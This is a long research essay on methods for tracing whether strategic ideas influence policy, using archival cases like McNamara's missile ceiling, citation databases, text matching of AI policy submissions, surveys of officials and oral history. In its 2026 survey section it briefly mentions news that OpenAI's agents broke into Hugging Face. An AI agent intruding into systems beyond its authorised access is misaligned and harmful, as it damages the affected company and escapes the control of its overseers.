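### A ceiling or a requirement?

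The criterion did not determine the size of the force. Gordon pointed out that, on expected assumptions, the United States could meet the criterion in 1969 with its bombers, submarines and other missiles, without any Minutemen. On pessimistic assumptions, the country needed about 1,000 Minutemen. Kaysen thought the pessimistic case very unlikely because it assumed that six things would all go wrong. He calculated that if each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all six was one in 64.

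McNamara did not follow his model when it supported fewer than 950 missiles, so the model fails the test of whether its user follows it against his own interest. Gordon listed the arguments against a cut, including that the other Chiefs had agreed to McNamara's figures and that Congress might not accept a military budget with no further build-up. Kaysen believed the analysis would justify 950 missiles just as well as 1,200, but did not press the point, partly because the first year's saving would be small and partly because he did not want to give supporters of Senator Barry Goldwater, a Republican who wanted larger nuclear forces, something to attack.

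There is more evidence that analysis helped McNamara refuse a larger force. The Air Force plan for 2,300 silo missiles is the most obvious option that someone may have dropped because of the model's results. The November 1961 reviewers wrote that the analysis had convinced them. But most of them already thought McNamara's own plan was too large, and Taylor wanted to move money to conventional forces, so they would probably have opposed the Air Force anyway. The analysis more likely influenced McNamara, although he too seems to have been looking for a limit. William Kaufmann, a strategist who advised him, recalled that McNamara kept asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?", in a 1996 interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. The article describes the assumptions behind the percentages as arbitrary.

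Assured destruction was well suited to this purpose. A plan to destroy enemy missiles gives the Air Force a reason to ask for more weapons whenever the enemy builds more, but a standard based on destroying cities does not, as long as enough American weapons survive to reach them. The best reading of the file is that McNamara adopted the criterion to defend a ceiling he already had, at a level he thought Congress and the services would tolerate.

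Some officials learned the new vocabulary without changing how they calculated the number of missiles needed. A defence of the 1,200 figure in the National Security Archive recommends one reliable missile for each urgent target, as a sound basis for both assured destruction and damage limitation. The writer counted about 1,000 such targets. But destroying cities does not require a missile for every urgent military target, so the calculation did not depend on assured destruction.

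### Kuklick and the replies

In *Blind Oracles* (2006), a study of intellectuals and American foreign policy from the 1940s to the Vietnam War, the American historian Bruce Kuklick argues that politicians mostly chose policies for political reasons and that the strategists supplied, at best, a rationale. The exceptions were people such as Henry Kissinger, who understood how power worked and held it themselves.

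Much of the missile case fits Kuklick's thesis. McNamara's arguments changed each year while his numbers stayed about the same, and in private he defended those numbers by referring to Congress. But politics alone doesn't easily explain why the force was so much smaller than the Air Force wanted. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in missiles, and the November reviewers expected the public, which wanted ever more missiles, to resist a slowdown. Kuklick's defenders could reply that McNamara had ordinary reasons to economise, and that by September 1961 US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets had only 25 to 50 working launchers for intercontinental missiles. Those reasons might have led him to limit the force without any strategic theory, though perhaps not to the same size.

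Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) gives the strategists a larger role. It follows the RAND researchers and their colleagues into McNamara's Pentagon, where early in 1961 they briefed him on striking Soviet forces while sparing cities. The dates support Kaplan, since the briefings came first and by September McNamara was justifying his force in similar terms. A year later he had begun to play the idea down, and neither change had much effect on the number of missiles. So the briefings probably influenced his declaratory policy (what the government said its strategy was) more than the number of missiles he bought. Whether they influenced operational targeting plans is a separate question.

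In *History and Strategy* (1991), the Cold War historian Marc Trachtenberg weighs strategic ideas episode by episode and finds that their importance varied. His approach suggests asking about the kind of weapons as well as the number. In 1961 McNamara refused to buy 52 more B-52 bombers, partly because bombers sat on a few unprotected bases and depended on warning to survive. He calculated that one wing of B-52s would cost as much as 250 Minutemen in silos or six missile submarines. This is the reasoning of deterrence theory, and it went against what a powerful service wanted, so influence is more plausible here than for the figure of 1,000. It is not certain, because McNamara had other objections to the bombers, including their cost, and the Eisenhower administration had already started both the Minuteman and the submarine programmes.

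Participants also defended their work. In *How much is enough?* (1971), Enthoven and Smith present assured destruction as a yardstick for judging when the country had bought enough, and they acknowledge that choosing the level of damage took judgement. Enthoven had a reputation to protect, since he was the analyst whose rationales Kaysen had distrusted. But their claim is fairly modest and compatible with the view that McNamara wanted a ceiling. It conflicts with Kuklick only if the ceiling would have been the same without the yardstick.

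### What the files leave out

Classification affects even this well-documented case. The State Department published *Memorandum from Kaysen to Bundy, July 22* (1961) with both pages withheld. In McNamara's September draft, censors removed his pessimistic estimate of the share of Minutemen that a Soviet attack would destroy in their silos. Without it, nobody outside the government can rerun the calculation to check whether the assumptions were chosen to fit the result. Secrecy also tends to make models seem to have been used later than they were, because the first use may be recorded in a file that nobody has opened.

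Much of the decision-making was oral. The National Security Council, the formal body for such decisions, met 49 times from 1961 to 1963, compared with 123 times in the previous three years, according to the State Department. Bundy told his staff that they could find out the real policy towards a country by adding up the actions the president had approved. A secretary of defense would not put a remark like McNamara's about getting murdered by Congress in a formal memorandum. Much of the evidence on the other side is oral too. For McNamara's briefing, the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Report No. 50 refers readers to Kaplan's book, which relied on interviews.

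Most of the surviving papers were meant to persuade. McNamara wrote his draft memoranda to win over a president whom the services were lobbying for something else. An author in that position records his best reasons, which are often analytical even when his motives are not, so the papers make models look more influential than they were. Gordon and Kaysen were also advocates, and both wanted lower numbers, so their doubts about the model's role should be discounted somewhat.

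Finally, the files of a secretary who prevailed are easier to find than those of the officers he overruled, because editors choose documents that explain what the government did. A historian who starts with McNamara's papers will find his model throughout them. To see whether it changed anyone's mind, she also needs the records of congressional committees and of the Air Force, whose officers had to give up missiles. Models that officials considered and then ignored are even harder to trace, because few people keep records of arguments that had no effect.

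### How a late model can affect the next decision

A model applied too late to influence one decision can still influence the next. Once McNamara had told the president in writing what level of destruction was enough, other officials could hold him to it. Within four weeks, Gordon used McNamara's table to argue that the country could put off 50 additional missiles and delay other parts of the programme, saving $571 million in the 1965 budget.

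A year later the goal dropped from 1,200 to 1,000, the number at which McNamara's pessimistic table had just met his standard. The standard may have constrained him here. By the counterfactual definition, though, we would have to know that he would have kept the other 200 missiles without it, and he had other reasons to cut. Improved Minutemen were on their way, and Gordon had observed that Congress and the public might now accept a slower build-up. The evidence would be in the 1964 budget papers. If they show that someone defended 1,200 and lost because the force already met the standard, the standard mattered. If they show that McNamara's staff chose 1,000 first and then checked it against the standard, the standard was again a justification.

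The limit on missiles lasted, but it did not cover warheads. From 1970 the United States put several warheads on many of its missiles, so the total number of warheads rose steeply while the number of Minutemen stayed at 1,000. Pentagon officials had defended this partly as insurance against Soviet missile defences, which might otherwise stop too many warheads from reaching Soviet cities. They were using the criterion with which McNamara had held down the number of missiles to argue for more warheads.

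## Citations and matching text in policy documents

Archival work on a single decision can take months, and most decisions leave fewer records than McNamara's missile decisions did. Citation tracing covers far more decisions with less effort. Software scans published policy documents for references to research, and investigators count the papers that officials and their advisers cite. But a citation is only the second rung of the ladder from exposure to a changed world, and it is hard to establish any higher rung from citations.

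### How Overton finds a citation

Most recent studies use Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019. It collects documents written mainly by or for policymakers, defined broadly to include white papers, parliamentary transcripts, clinical guidelines and think tank reports. In *Three things we've learned about policy citations*, Overton acknowledges that think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation don't make policy. A "policy citation" may therefore come from someone trying to influence a government from outside.

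Policy documents rarely have tidy bibliographies. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* explains that the company's software splits each text into paragraphs and scores them for signs of a reference, such as italics, author names or "et al." If a paragraph scores high enough, the software extracts the title, source and year, searches for them in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, and accepts a result that is similar enough to the original paragraph. Overton would rather miss a reference than match one incorrectly. It aims for at least 98% of its matches to be correct and to find at least 80% of the references, and says it finds 95% or more in most English-language sources that cite journal articles. It can't match a paper that Crossref does not list, unless it has indexed the paper separately as a policy document.

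Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined Overton as it stood in June 2025, when it held 17.5 million documents. Only 7.7% contained a scholarly reference that the software had detected, and the share varied greatly with the kind of publisher:

| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents with a scholarly reference |
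|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Other, mainly repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% |

The United States accounts for 40% of the documents in the database, and English-language documents contain 83% of the scholarly references. Coverage is thin before 2009, so the database is nearly useless for studying the Cold War. Documents on law and politics cite less research than those on health or economics. The software has trouble matching references in Chinese and Japanese, so anyone studying an AI race between the United States and China will have much better data on the American side.

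Trends in citation rates are also easy to misread. Szomszor and Adie (2022) analysed an earlier and much smaller version of the Overton database and found a scholarly reference in about 12% of the files. The share has since fallen. Governments may have lost interest in research, but Overton has also been adding government documents, which rarely cite it. Murat and colleagues could not tell how much of the decline was real.

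Szomszor and Overton's founder, Adie, also compared the database's counts with what British researchers had told their funders about their influence on policy. Across 67,702 projects the correlation was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is some evidence that the database picks up what researchers notice. But the researchers' reports included citations in policy documents, so the two measures partly record the same events. Neither measure shows whether the citing official would have decided differently without the research.

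### Direct and indirect paths

A ministry document can cite a paper, or cite a report that cites the paper. *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first path direct and the second indirect. It also records whether a path is reinforced, meaning that several chains of citation connect the document to the paper. For example, a ministry document might cite two reports that both cite the same race model.

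They applied this scheme to 9,963 policy documents about AI and more than 1.6 million links from those documents to research articles. About 6% of the paths were direct and 94% indirect, and roughly half were reinforced. The indirect paths often passed through documents from intergovernmental organisations. Documents from these organisations and the European Union tended to link to research indirectly and by several routes, whereas national governments such as Spain and Singapore cited more of it directly.

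Cao and colleagues conclude that research affects AI policy mostly indirectly. This is plausible, but the 94% share of indirect links partly reflects how links are counted. An official who cites one long report acquires an indirect link to every paper in its bibliography, perhaps hundreds of them, without having opened any. The study's figures work out at about 160 links per document, of which about ten are direct. The number of indirect links therefore depends more on the length of the cited works' bibliographies than on what the official read.

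Citation chains help an investigator decide what to read next. For example, a ministry might cite an intergovernmental report that cites the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the report says only that competition reduces safety, the ministry cannot have learned from it that publishing every team's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. If the ministry's paper makes that second claim, the investigator has to find out how else the claim reached the ministry.

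Several citations may also trace back to one group of people. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows*, linked 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations to their authors, and found that a small group of scientists who often write together dominated the cited work. Ten reports citing members of such a group are therefore not ten independent signs that a model persuaded people.

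### What each party cites

Citation data can also provide evidence about selection. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined reports and hearings of United States congressional committees from 1995 onwards, along with publications from 121 ideological think tanks, which together contained 424,199 references to 191,244 papers. Among papers cited at least twice in these sources, they counted those cited by sources on both the left and the right.

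Furnas and Wang found that only 6.7% of the papers in their comparison were cited by both parties. When they shuffled the party labels at random, keeping each paper's number of citations the same, the share rose to 14.1%. The overlap also fell short of chance within individual fields and policy topics, so differences in the subjects the parties dealt with are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In computer science, the overlap was only 20–25% of the level expected by chance.

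The natural explanation is that each party selects papers for their conclusions, but the parties may just hear from experts who know different literatures. The study assigns each committee document to the majority party, although the minority has witnesses too. This method probably makes the parties look more alike than they are.

Think tank publications that cited bipartisan papers received 4.16 policy citations on average, compared with 2.64 for those that cited only one side's papers. They still received 37% more after adjusting for publisher, year, topic and other differences. Furnas and Wang suggest that using such research may bring credibility, but they describe their results as correlational. Careful authors may choose well-known papers and also write reports that people want to cite.

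If both parties cited the same race model, it would be harder to explain the citations by partisan selection. The model still might not have changed any minds, since the two parties could cite it to support opposite policies.

### Where citation counts go wrong

Some documents list a study as a reference but make no use of it in their text. *From evidence to impact* (Distel, Grimpe and Poetz, 2026) used language-processing software on clinical guidelines for diabetes and found many of these "token" citations. They tended to go to studies with many scholarly citations, which suggests that the guidelines were following academic fame. Diabetes guidelines are supposed to rest on medical evidence, and national AI strategies have no similar requirement, so token citations are probably at least as common in them.

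Influence also occurs without formal citation. Distel and colleagues also found many "hidden" citations, where the text draws on a study missing from the references. Hidden citations were associated with experts' ratings of how much the research had helped patients and carers. The study did not highlight such an association for token citations. In this field, counting formal references would miss some of the research that mattered most. In surveys that Haunschild and colleagues review, policymakers rank academic literature among their least common sources and prefer colleagues or direct contact with experts. An official who learned deterrence theory in conversation may have no document to cite.

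Many important documents cite no sources or remain secret. A citation search would have found no trace of Schelling in Kennedy's Berlin plan, whether or not his paper influenced it. Finding no citation, like finding no memo, therefore lowers the probability of influence only slightly.

Overton says that policy documents often cite a blog post or news story about research instead of the research itself, so the paper receives no credit. Conversely, a paper can receive credit when an author copies its reference from someone else's bibliography without reading it. A shared misprint, such as the same wrong page number in both documents, is good evidence of copying.

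Delay also distorts the counts. Research cited in policy documents is about ten years old on average, according to Szomszor and Adie. Papers from 2005 received the most policy citations seven years after publication and papers from 2015 after two, though the growth of the database may explain much of that difference. A count made soon after a model appears will understate its eventual use. Governments often publish a strategy some time after settling its content, so the published document can cite a paper that came out too late to influence the decisions in it.

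### References to works that do not exist

In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the United States health secretary, published a report on chronic disease in children. It had more than 500 references, and a week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as an author of one of them, told NOTUS she had not written it. The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the web addresses in the references. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version.

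A similar case followed in Australia, where the consulting firm Deloitte had reviewed an automated system for penalising jobseekers for a fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay part of the fee. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed.

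That last detail is a small counterfactual test. If the recommendations stay the same after someone removes the false references, those references were not supporting them. Deloitte could reply, perhaps correctly, that other evidence, such as its examination of the system itself, had supported the recommendations all along, but that would also mean they did not depend on the references.

Overton's software would miss most invented citations. An invented title normally matches nothing in Crossref, so the software drops it, just as it drops a genuine report that Crossref does not list. An investigator therefore has to check the unmatched references by hand. If several are invented, the genuine references in the same document deserve less weight too, since the author may not have read those either.

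Chatbots also make a strategic model's influence harder to trace. An official may ask one for the arguments about AI races and receive a fair summary of a formal model without its source. She could then act on the model without knowing it existed, and a search for citations would not detect its influence.

### Comparing the words themselves

Text matching compares the wording of documents instead of their references. An investigator looks for passages from companies' or campaigners' submissions to a government that recur in the document it later published. The simplest programs break both texts into overlapping runs of perhaps six words and list the runs that appear in both. Others align longer passages and tolerate a few changed words, much as biologists compare DNA sequences. In 2015, John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp used alignment to trace parts of the Affordable Care Act,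 the American health insurance law, to earlier bills.

The investigator should first discard phrases that everyone uses. "Critical infrastructure" would appear in thousands of submissions on AI, so finding it in the final text is not evidence that any one of them had influence. The most informative matches, such as a newly coined term, an odd figure or a repeated mistake, appear in one submission, in the final document and almost nowhere else.

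Paraphrase is harder to detect. Furnas and Wang matched papers on similar topics with software that turns each paper into a long list of numbers, so that similar papers get similar lists. An investigator could compare paragraphs in the same way, but two paragraphs on export controls will get similar lists even if neither writer has read the other's work.

After finding a real match, the investigator still needs to know which text came first and whether both borrowed from a third. Even a passage copied word for word may have changed only the document's wording. An official who had already decided on a policy may have copied the passage because it described that policy well.

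### OpenAI and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan shows how a policy can match a proposal because the government already agreed with it. On 23 January 2025, President Trump ordered a plan to sustain American dominance in AI. On 6 February the government asked the public what the plan should contain, and it received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI submitted its proposals on 13 March. The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July.

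OpenAI relied heavily on the race rationale to argue for relief from state AI laws and for keeping the legal freedom to train its models on copyrighted material. It warned that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost that freedom, "the race for AI is effectively over."

A program comparing the two documents would find the word "burdensome" in both. OpenAI objected to "overly burdensome state laws", and the plan contained a similar objection to states with burdensome AI regulations. But the government had already used the word in its February request for comments, which called for a plan that would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. OpenAI was partly repeating the government's own language. The language about winning also predated OpenAI's submission, since the stated aim of the January order was American dominance. Officials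 would have been about as likely to use this language if OpenAI had sent nothing, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The passage on state laws is a better candidate for influence, since neither the order nor the request had singled those laws out. But Google also asked for federal rules to override state ones, and the industry had been fighting state bills since before the election. The plan also gave OpenAI less than it asked for, directing federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money rather than exempting companies from those rules. The evidence fits pressure from the whole industry much better than it fits OpenAI's letter, and it also fits an administration that already disliked regulation.

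The plan made no recommendation on copyright, so there is no text to match. But in a speech on the day it came out, Trump took a position close to OpenAI's. He said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their systems learn from, and pointed out that China was not doing so. A comparison of the written documents would miss the speech, so the lack of matching text does not show that OpenAI's argument failed.

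Drafts of the plan would help more than better software, but the government published the comments and not the drafts. If the passage on state laws was in a draft from early March, OpenAI's submission could not have been its source, although earlier conversations with officials might have been. If the passage first appeared in April, along with wording found only in one company's submission, the case for influence would be much stronger.

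### Have governments cited the race models?

There is no reliable count of government documents that cite formal models of an AI race, and the large studies of AI policy are too coarse to supply one. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used the Overton database to map the science behind AI policy documents and found that they cite mainly high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Cao and colleagues sort their articles by country and discipline. A handful of game theory papers would not be visible in either analysis.

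The search would not be difficult. It should begin with a list of race models and every version of each. Armstrong and colleagues' paper circulated as a technical report in 2013 and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, so a reference might give either. Other race models have appeared only as preprints on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. arXiv registers its papers with DataCite, not Crossref, as the record for the preprint by Murat and colleagues shows, so Overton probably misses many references to papers that exist only on arXiv.

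*MAIR* (2021), a study of research and regulation on explainable AI, searched the text of 196 policy documents directly for mentions of 164,105 papers. It counted a match when a document contained a paper's arXiv identifier, or its title and an author's name. The search found 202 links between 37 of the documents and 146 of the papers. A similar search for race models would need a much shorter list of papers and could cover many more documents, including national strategies, legislative hearings and the intergovernmental reports that other documents cite.

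An investigator would then have to read each passage and record what the citation supports. A footnote attached to a remark that many experts worry about an AI race is weak evidence of influence, because the author could have written the same sentence without any model. A government paper that cited Armstrong and colleagues while advising against publishing every laboratory's capabilities would be much stronger evidence. The investigator should also search for that advice in documents without references, and check whether each document came before or after the decision it concerns.

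An evaluator should expect few hits in government papers, which rarely cite any research, and more in the publications of think tanks and intergovernmental organisations. A search that found none would be only weak evidence that the models had not influenced officials. Several hits in think tank reports would show that the models had reached people who advise governments, and the evaluator could then find out who in government had read those reports.

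## Surveys and interviews of officials

Documents seldom record whether an official knows a theory, believes it or thinks it affected her work. A researcher can ask her directly, though she may be wrong about her own reasoning.

### How the 2011 survey worked

The finding that 56% of officials saw an influence from mutual assured destruction comes from a survey that Avey and Desch ran in 2011. They used government directories to list the posts in seven agencies that had involved making, analysing or carrying out national security policy from about 1989 to 2008, leaving out those that mainly involved management, coordination or legal advice. They then searched *Who's Who* and the web for the people who had held these posts and found contact details for 915. Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to two presidents, signed the invitation, and 234 officials completed the survey.

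About 44% of the respondents had held posts that require Senate confirmation, and they had spent an average of 24 years in government. But officials who answer professors' questions about social science probably value it more than those who don't. About 122 people said that mutual assured destruction influenced their work, and about 95 said that it did not. If we assume nothing about the officials who didn't answer, the share of all 915 who were influenced could be anywhere from 13% to 90%. Both extremes are implausible, but the usual margin of error for a survey of this size would be far too narrow.

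Avey and Desch asked officials the same five questions about each of six theories: whether they had heard of it, how they had learned about it, how confident they were that it was correct, how useful it was to policymakers, and whether it influenced their work for the government. They asked the last four questions only of officials who had heard of the theory, so each theory's influence figure has a different base. The last column below multiplies the published percentages to put the theories on the same base.

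| Theory | Had heard of it | Said it influenced their work, among those who had heard of it and answered | Said so, as a share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction | 99% | 56% of 217 | 54% |
| Population-centric counter-insurgency (protecting civilians matters more than conventional force) | 70% | 65% of 153 | 45% |
| Waltz's realism (the distribution of power drives states more than domestic politics does) | 69% | 54% of 150 | 36% |
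| Huntington's clash of civilizations (civilizations will matter more than states) | 90% | 32% of 201 | 27% |
| Democratic peace (democracies rarely fight each other) | 56% | 47% of 123 | 26% |
| Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility (leaders weigh costs and benefits and act rationally) | 21% | 45% of 44 | 9% |

Among everyone asked, six times as many officials reported an influence from mutual assured destruction as from expected utility. Expected utility looks almost as influential when the figures for each approach include only officials who knew it by name. But only 44 people answered the question about expected utility, and officials who know a specialised approach by name are more likely than their colleagues to have used it.

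The last column is also flawed because it counts officials who have never heard a theory's name as uninfluenced by it. The survey described expected utility only to people who had already said they knew it. Many of the other 79% must have assumed at some point that a foreign leader would weigh costs and benefits. The survey can't show whether they got that idea from Bueno de Mesquita's work, an economics course or common sense.

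### Useful, believed and influential

Officials distinguished a theory's usefulness from its accuracy. Only 37% of those who knew the clash of civilizations were at least somewhat confident that it was accurate, but 69% thought it at least somewhat useful for policymakers. One respondent commented that a false idea can still have explanatory power if someone powerful believes it, which may explain the gap. Mutual assured destruction scored 86% on both accuracy and usefulness, 30 points higher than on influence over officials' own work. Asking only whether a theory was useful would therefore overstate how many officials thought it had affected their work.

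It also matters where officials learned a theory. Of those who knew about population-centric counter-insurgency, 45% had read the Army and Marine Corps manual on it. An officer who had to work from that manual would correctly report an influence whatever he thought of the theory, which Weiss calls imposed use. Of those who knew the democratic peace thesis, 37% had read about it in the National Security Strategies of 1994 and 2002, which are presidents' official statements of policy. The thesis was already part of policy by then, so these officials' answers show that it spread through the government but can't explain how it got into the strategies.

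### What officials thought of formal models

Avey and Desch also asked officials about research methods. Formal models were rated very useful by 4% and somewhat useful by 36%, while 59% saw little or no use in them. Area studies (the study of particular regions) were rated very useful by 66%, and contemporary case studies by 60%. One official wrote that "lots of game theory is of questionable relevance", and another that most formal modelling had nothing to do with the decisions policymakers face. But a third official praised Thomas Schelling's game theory, and several others named his work on deterrence as an example of useful research.

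Officials can dislike formal models and still rely on ideas that came from one, because they encounter a strategist's conclusions in prose, often long after anybody has worked through the mathematics. If a survey asked officials whether they use formal models of an AI race, very few would probably say yes, but their answers would be weak evidence of whether the models' conclusions had reached them.

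A separate question asked officials which description best fit how they used the arguments of social science in their work. Of the 199 who answered, 13% (about 26 people) chose direct application, 69% intellectual background and 19% a common language. By comparison, 122 had said that mutual assured destruction influenced their work. Most of them probably meant something closer to one respondent's comment that social science in general "helps us frame our thinking, but does not have direct influence".

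### The surveys of 2017 and 2022

The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William and Mary, which helped with the first survey, has run two more. For the 2017–18 survey, Avey and Desch wanted a younger and more varied group, according to the Center for Political Studies (2018) at the University of Michigan. TRIP's *Policymaker Surveys* reports that 625 people who had worked under Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush or Obama replied between November 2017 and January 2018, including trade and development officials as well as security officials.

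Avey, Desch and colleagues (2021), in *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?*, concluded from this survey that officials often engage with academic ideas and that scholarly findings can shift their views. The evidence for a shift comes from experiments within the survey rather than from asking officials what influenced them. Officials said the main obstacles to using research were their own lack of time and work that was too abstract or came too late. They did not complain that it was too quantitative.

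This probably doesn't reflect a change of heart since 2011. That year, 71% of officials already rated quantitative analysis at least somewhat useful. Their complaint was about formal models, and "too abstract" may be the same complaint. The survey also found important differences between security officials and trade and development officials, so adding the latter two groups could move the averages even if nobody had changed their mind.

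For the third survey, reported in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) contacted 3,579 people who had served under Bush, Obama or Trump. Only 291 answered at least one question, a response rate of 8.13%, down from about 25% in 2011. About half worked in security. The report has no question on whether a particular theory influenced anyone's work, so we can't tell whether the 56% has since risen or fallen.

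Other questions aren't comparable across the years, even when they seem similar. In 2011, 74% of officials called academic books and articles at least somewhat important in giving them the information they needed for their jobs. In 2022, 20% listed academic work among their main sources on international affairs, but that survey allowed at most three choices, while in 2011 officials could rate every source highly.

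The answers about China changed so much that question wording probably doesn't explain all of the change. The share of officials who put China's rising power among the three most important foreign policy issues rose from 42% in 2011 to 74% in 2022. Of the 243 who estimated the chance of war between the United States and China over the next decade, 24% put it at 50% or higher, and just under half put it below 30%. This matters for tracing the race rationale, because an official who argued in 2025 that America must beat China to advanced AI may have been applying to AI a view of China that she had held for years.

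Officials and scholars can agree without either having persuaded the other. *MAD and Taboo* compares the views of 320 current and former security officials with those of 1,303 international relations scholars. Majorities in both groups were confident that nuclear weapons deter attack and doubted that they help a country coerce others. The groups might have influenced each other, or both might have drawn these conclusions from the Cold War.

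### A survey on AI in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed security practitioners about AI between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the work, is not neutral, since it published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that they invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and that 111 completed the survey. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the United States government. They acknowledge that their sample probably has too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue, so the results shouldn't be compared with TRIP's as if both surveys sampled the same population.

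A survey's dates can also affect its answers. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili points out that the survey opened just after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Respondents might have answered questions about control differently a month later.

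Of the respondents, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% expected it to reduce that risk and 27% were unsure. On AI development, 38% chose a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons were a goal that 61% wanted the United States to pursue and 10% opposed. In written comments, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that reduced capability.

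So the respondents were far from unanimous in accepting the race rationale, at least as a reason for speed. None of the published findings cover where they got their views. Someone who had read Armstrong and colleagues' model might well expect AI to increase the risk of escalation, but so might someone who had spent twenty years working on Chinese military policy.

A future survey could do better by asking whether a race would be safer or more dangerous if every laboratory knew exactly how far ahead its rivals were. It could then ask officials who answered "more dangerous", which is the model's less obvious answer, where they had come across the idea.

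### Interviewing one official at a time

In an interview, unlike in a survey, the researcher can ask what an official meant by "yes". One-to-one interviews work best when they cover one decision and the interviewer has already read the available documents, so that she knows the dates and can notice when an account contradicts them.

Before mentioning any theory, an interviewer should ask for the sequence of events, including who first raised the problem, what the official read or heard next, and whom he called. An official's unprompted mention of a model is much better evidence of influence than agreement with the interviewer's suggestion. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of officials influenced by a model would say so when asked directly, but so would 60% of those it hadn't influenced. If the probability of influence was 0.3 before the interview, a "yes" raises it to only 0.36. If 40%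 of influenced officials and 10% of the others would bring up the model themselves, an unprompted mention raises it from 0.3 to 0.63.

Interviewers can next ask about the options that were rejected. Asking "Would you have decided differently without this paper?" requires officials to imagine a hypothetical, and most people will answer with whatever fits their self-image. It is easier for them to remember which alternatives were under discussion in a given week, who favoured them and why they were dropped. If an alternative was still under consideration when the paper arrived and was dropped a few days later, the interviewer can investigate whether the paper contributed. If everyone had given up on it a month before, the paper came too late to affect its rejection.

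Specific memories are also easier to check. William Kaufmann's recollection that McNamara kept asking about a ceiling on missile numbers is useful because it reports words that other people in the room could confirm or deny. A statement that McNamara believed in deterrence would be much harder to check.

The interviewer should then check the account with other people, including those who lost the argument and the junior staff who wrote the drafts. She should ask each for their own version before describing anyone else's. Two officials who have both read the minister's memoirs are not fully independent witnesses. Anonymity encourages frankness but makes checking harder, because later researchers cannot go back to the same person. Even with these precautions, accounts given decades later suffer from failures of memory.

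### Why people misreport influence

Officials may claim to know or have used a theory to seem well read, or deny having taken a policy from a professor to seem independent. Because the bias can run in either direction, no standard correction will remove it. Sixteen of the 111 respondents to the 2026 survey answered in an interview, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that this may have led them to give more socially acceptable answers. One partial check is to add an invented theory to the list and count how many people claim to know it.

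"Influence" is also vague. Avey and Desch asked in the present tense about "the work you do", without naming a decision or a date, although many of the people on their list had left the posts that qualified them for it. A "yes" could mean that the theory settled a budget dispute in 1994, which could pass the counterfactual test, or only that the official remembers liking it in graduate school, which could not.

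Other officials don't know where their ideas came from. More than half of those who knew about mutual assured destruction had heard of it from colleagues, among other sources, and colleagues rarely name the author of an argument they pass on. Some officials make the opposite mistake and credit a famous book with a view they already held, when the book only expressed it well.

Surveying the strategists instead introduces a different bias, because academic careers reward visible achievement. In a survey of 971 American international relations scholars in late 2019, 69% had given media interviews and 63% had written opinion pieces or blog posts, while 49% had done consulting without public credit. Scholars interested in policy were also more likely to reply. About 21% of respondents had written for *The Monkey Cage*, a politics blog, compared with 12% of all the scholars contacted. The researchers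 could measure this gap because blog posts are public. Anyone repeating the 2011 survey could similarly compare the ranks and agencies of the officials who replied with those of the officials who didn't.

Only 5% of the same scholars admitted they had softened or withheld their opinions in case a sponsor disapproved, but 36% worried that other scholars who work on policy distort theirs. Most (87%) agreed that scholars bear some responsibility for the results if policymakers adopt their recommendations. This responsibility gives strategists a reason to claim credit for successful policies and play down their part in failed ones, so their accounts are most credible when they admit to influencing a failure.

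## Critical oral history and the reliability of memory

Critical oral history brings former participants, historians and declassified documents together in one discussion. This makes it harder for an official to dismiss a challenge by saying that the questioner wasn't there, as he could in a one-on-one interview. James Blight, a psychologist then at Harvard, developed the method from 1986 with Janet Lang and the political scientist David Welch. They first used it to study the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba.

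### How a conference works

Blight describes the preparation in the papers that Gould collected. The organisers recruited Kennedy's former advisers, including hawks, who had favoured force, and doves, who had not. They added specialists on Soviet motives, and scholars and journalists who knew the literature thoroughly. The National Security Archive supplied newly declassified papers. The organisers also used all available sources to compile an annotated chronology, which Blight considers essential.

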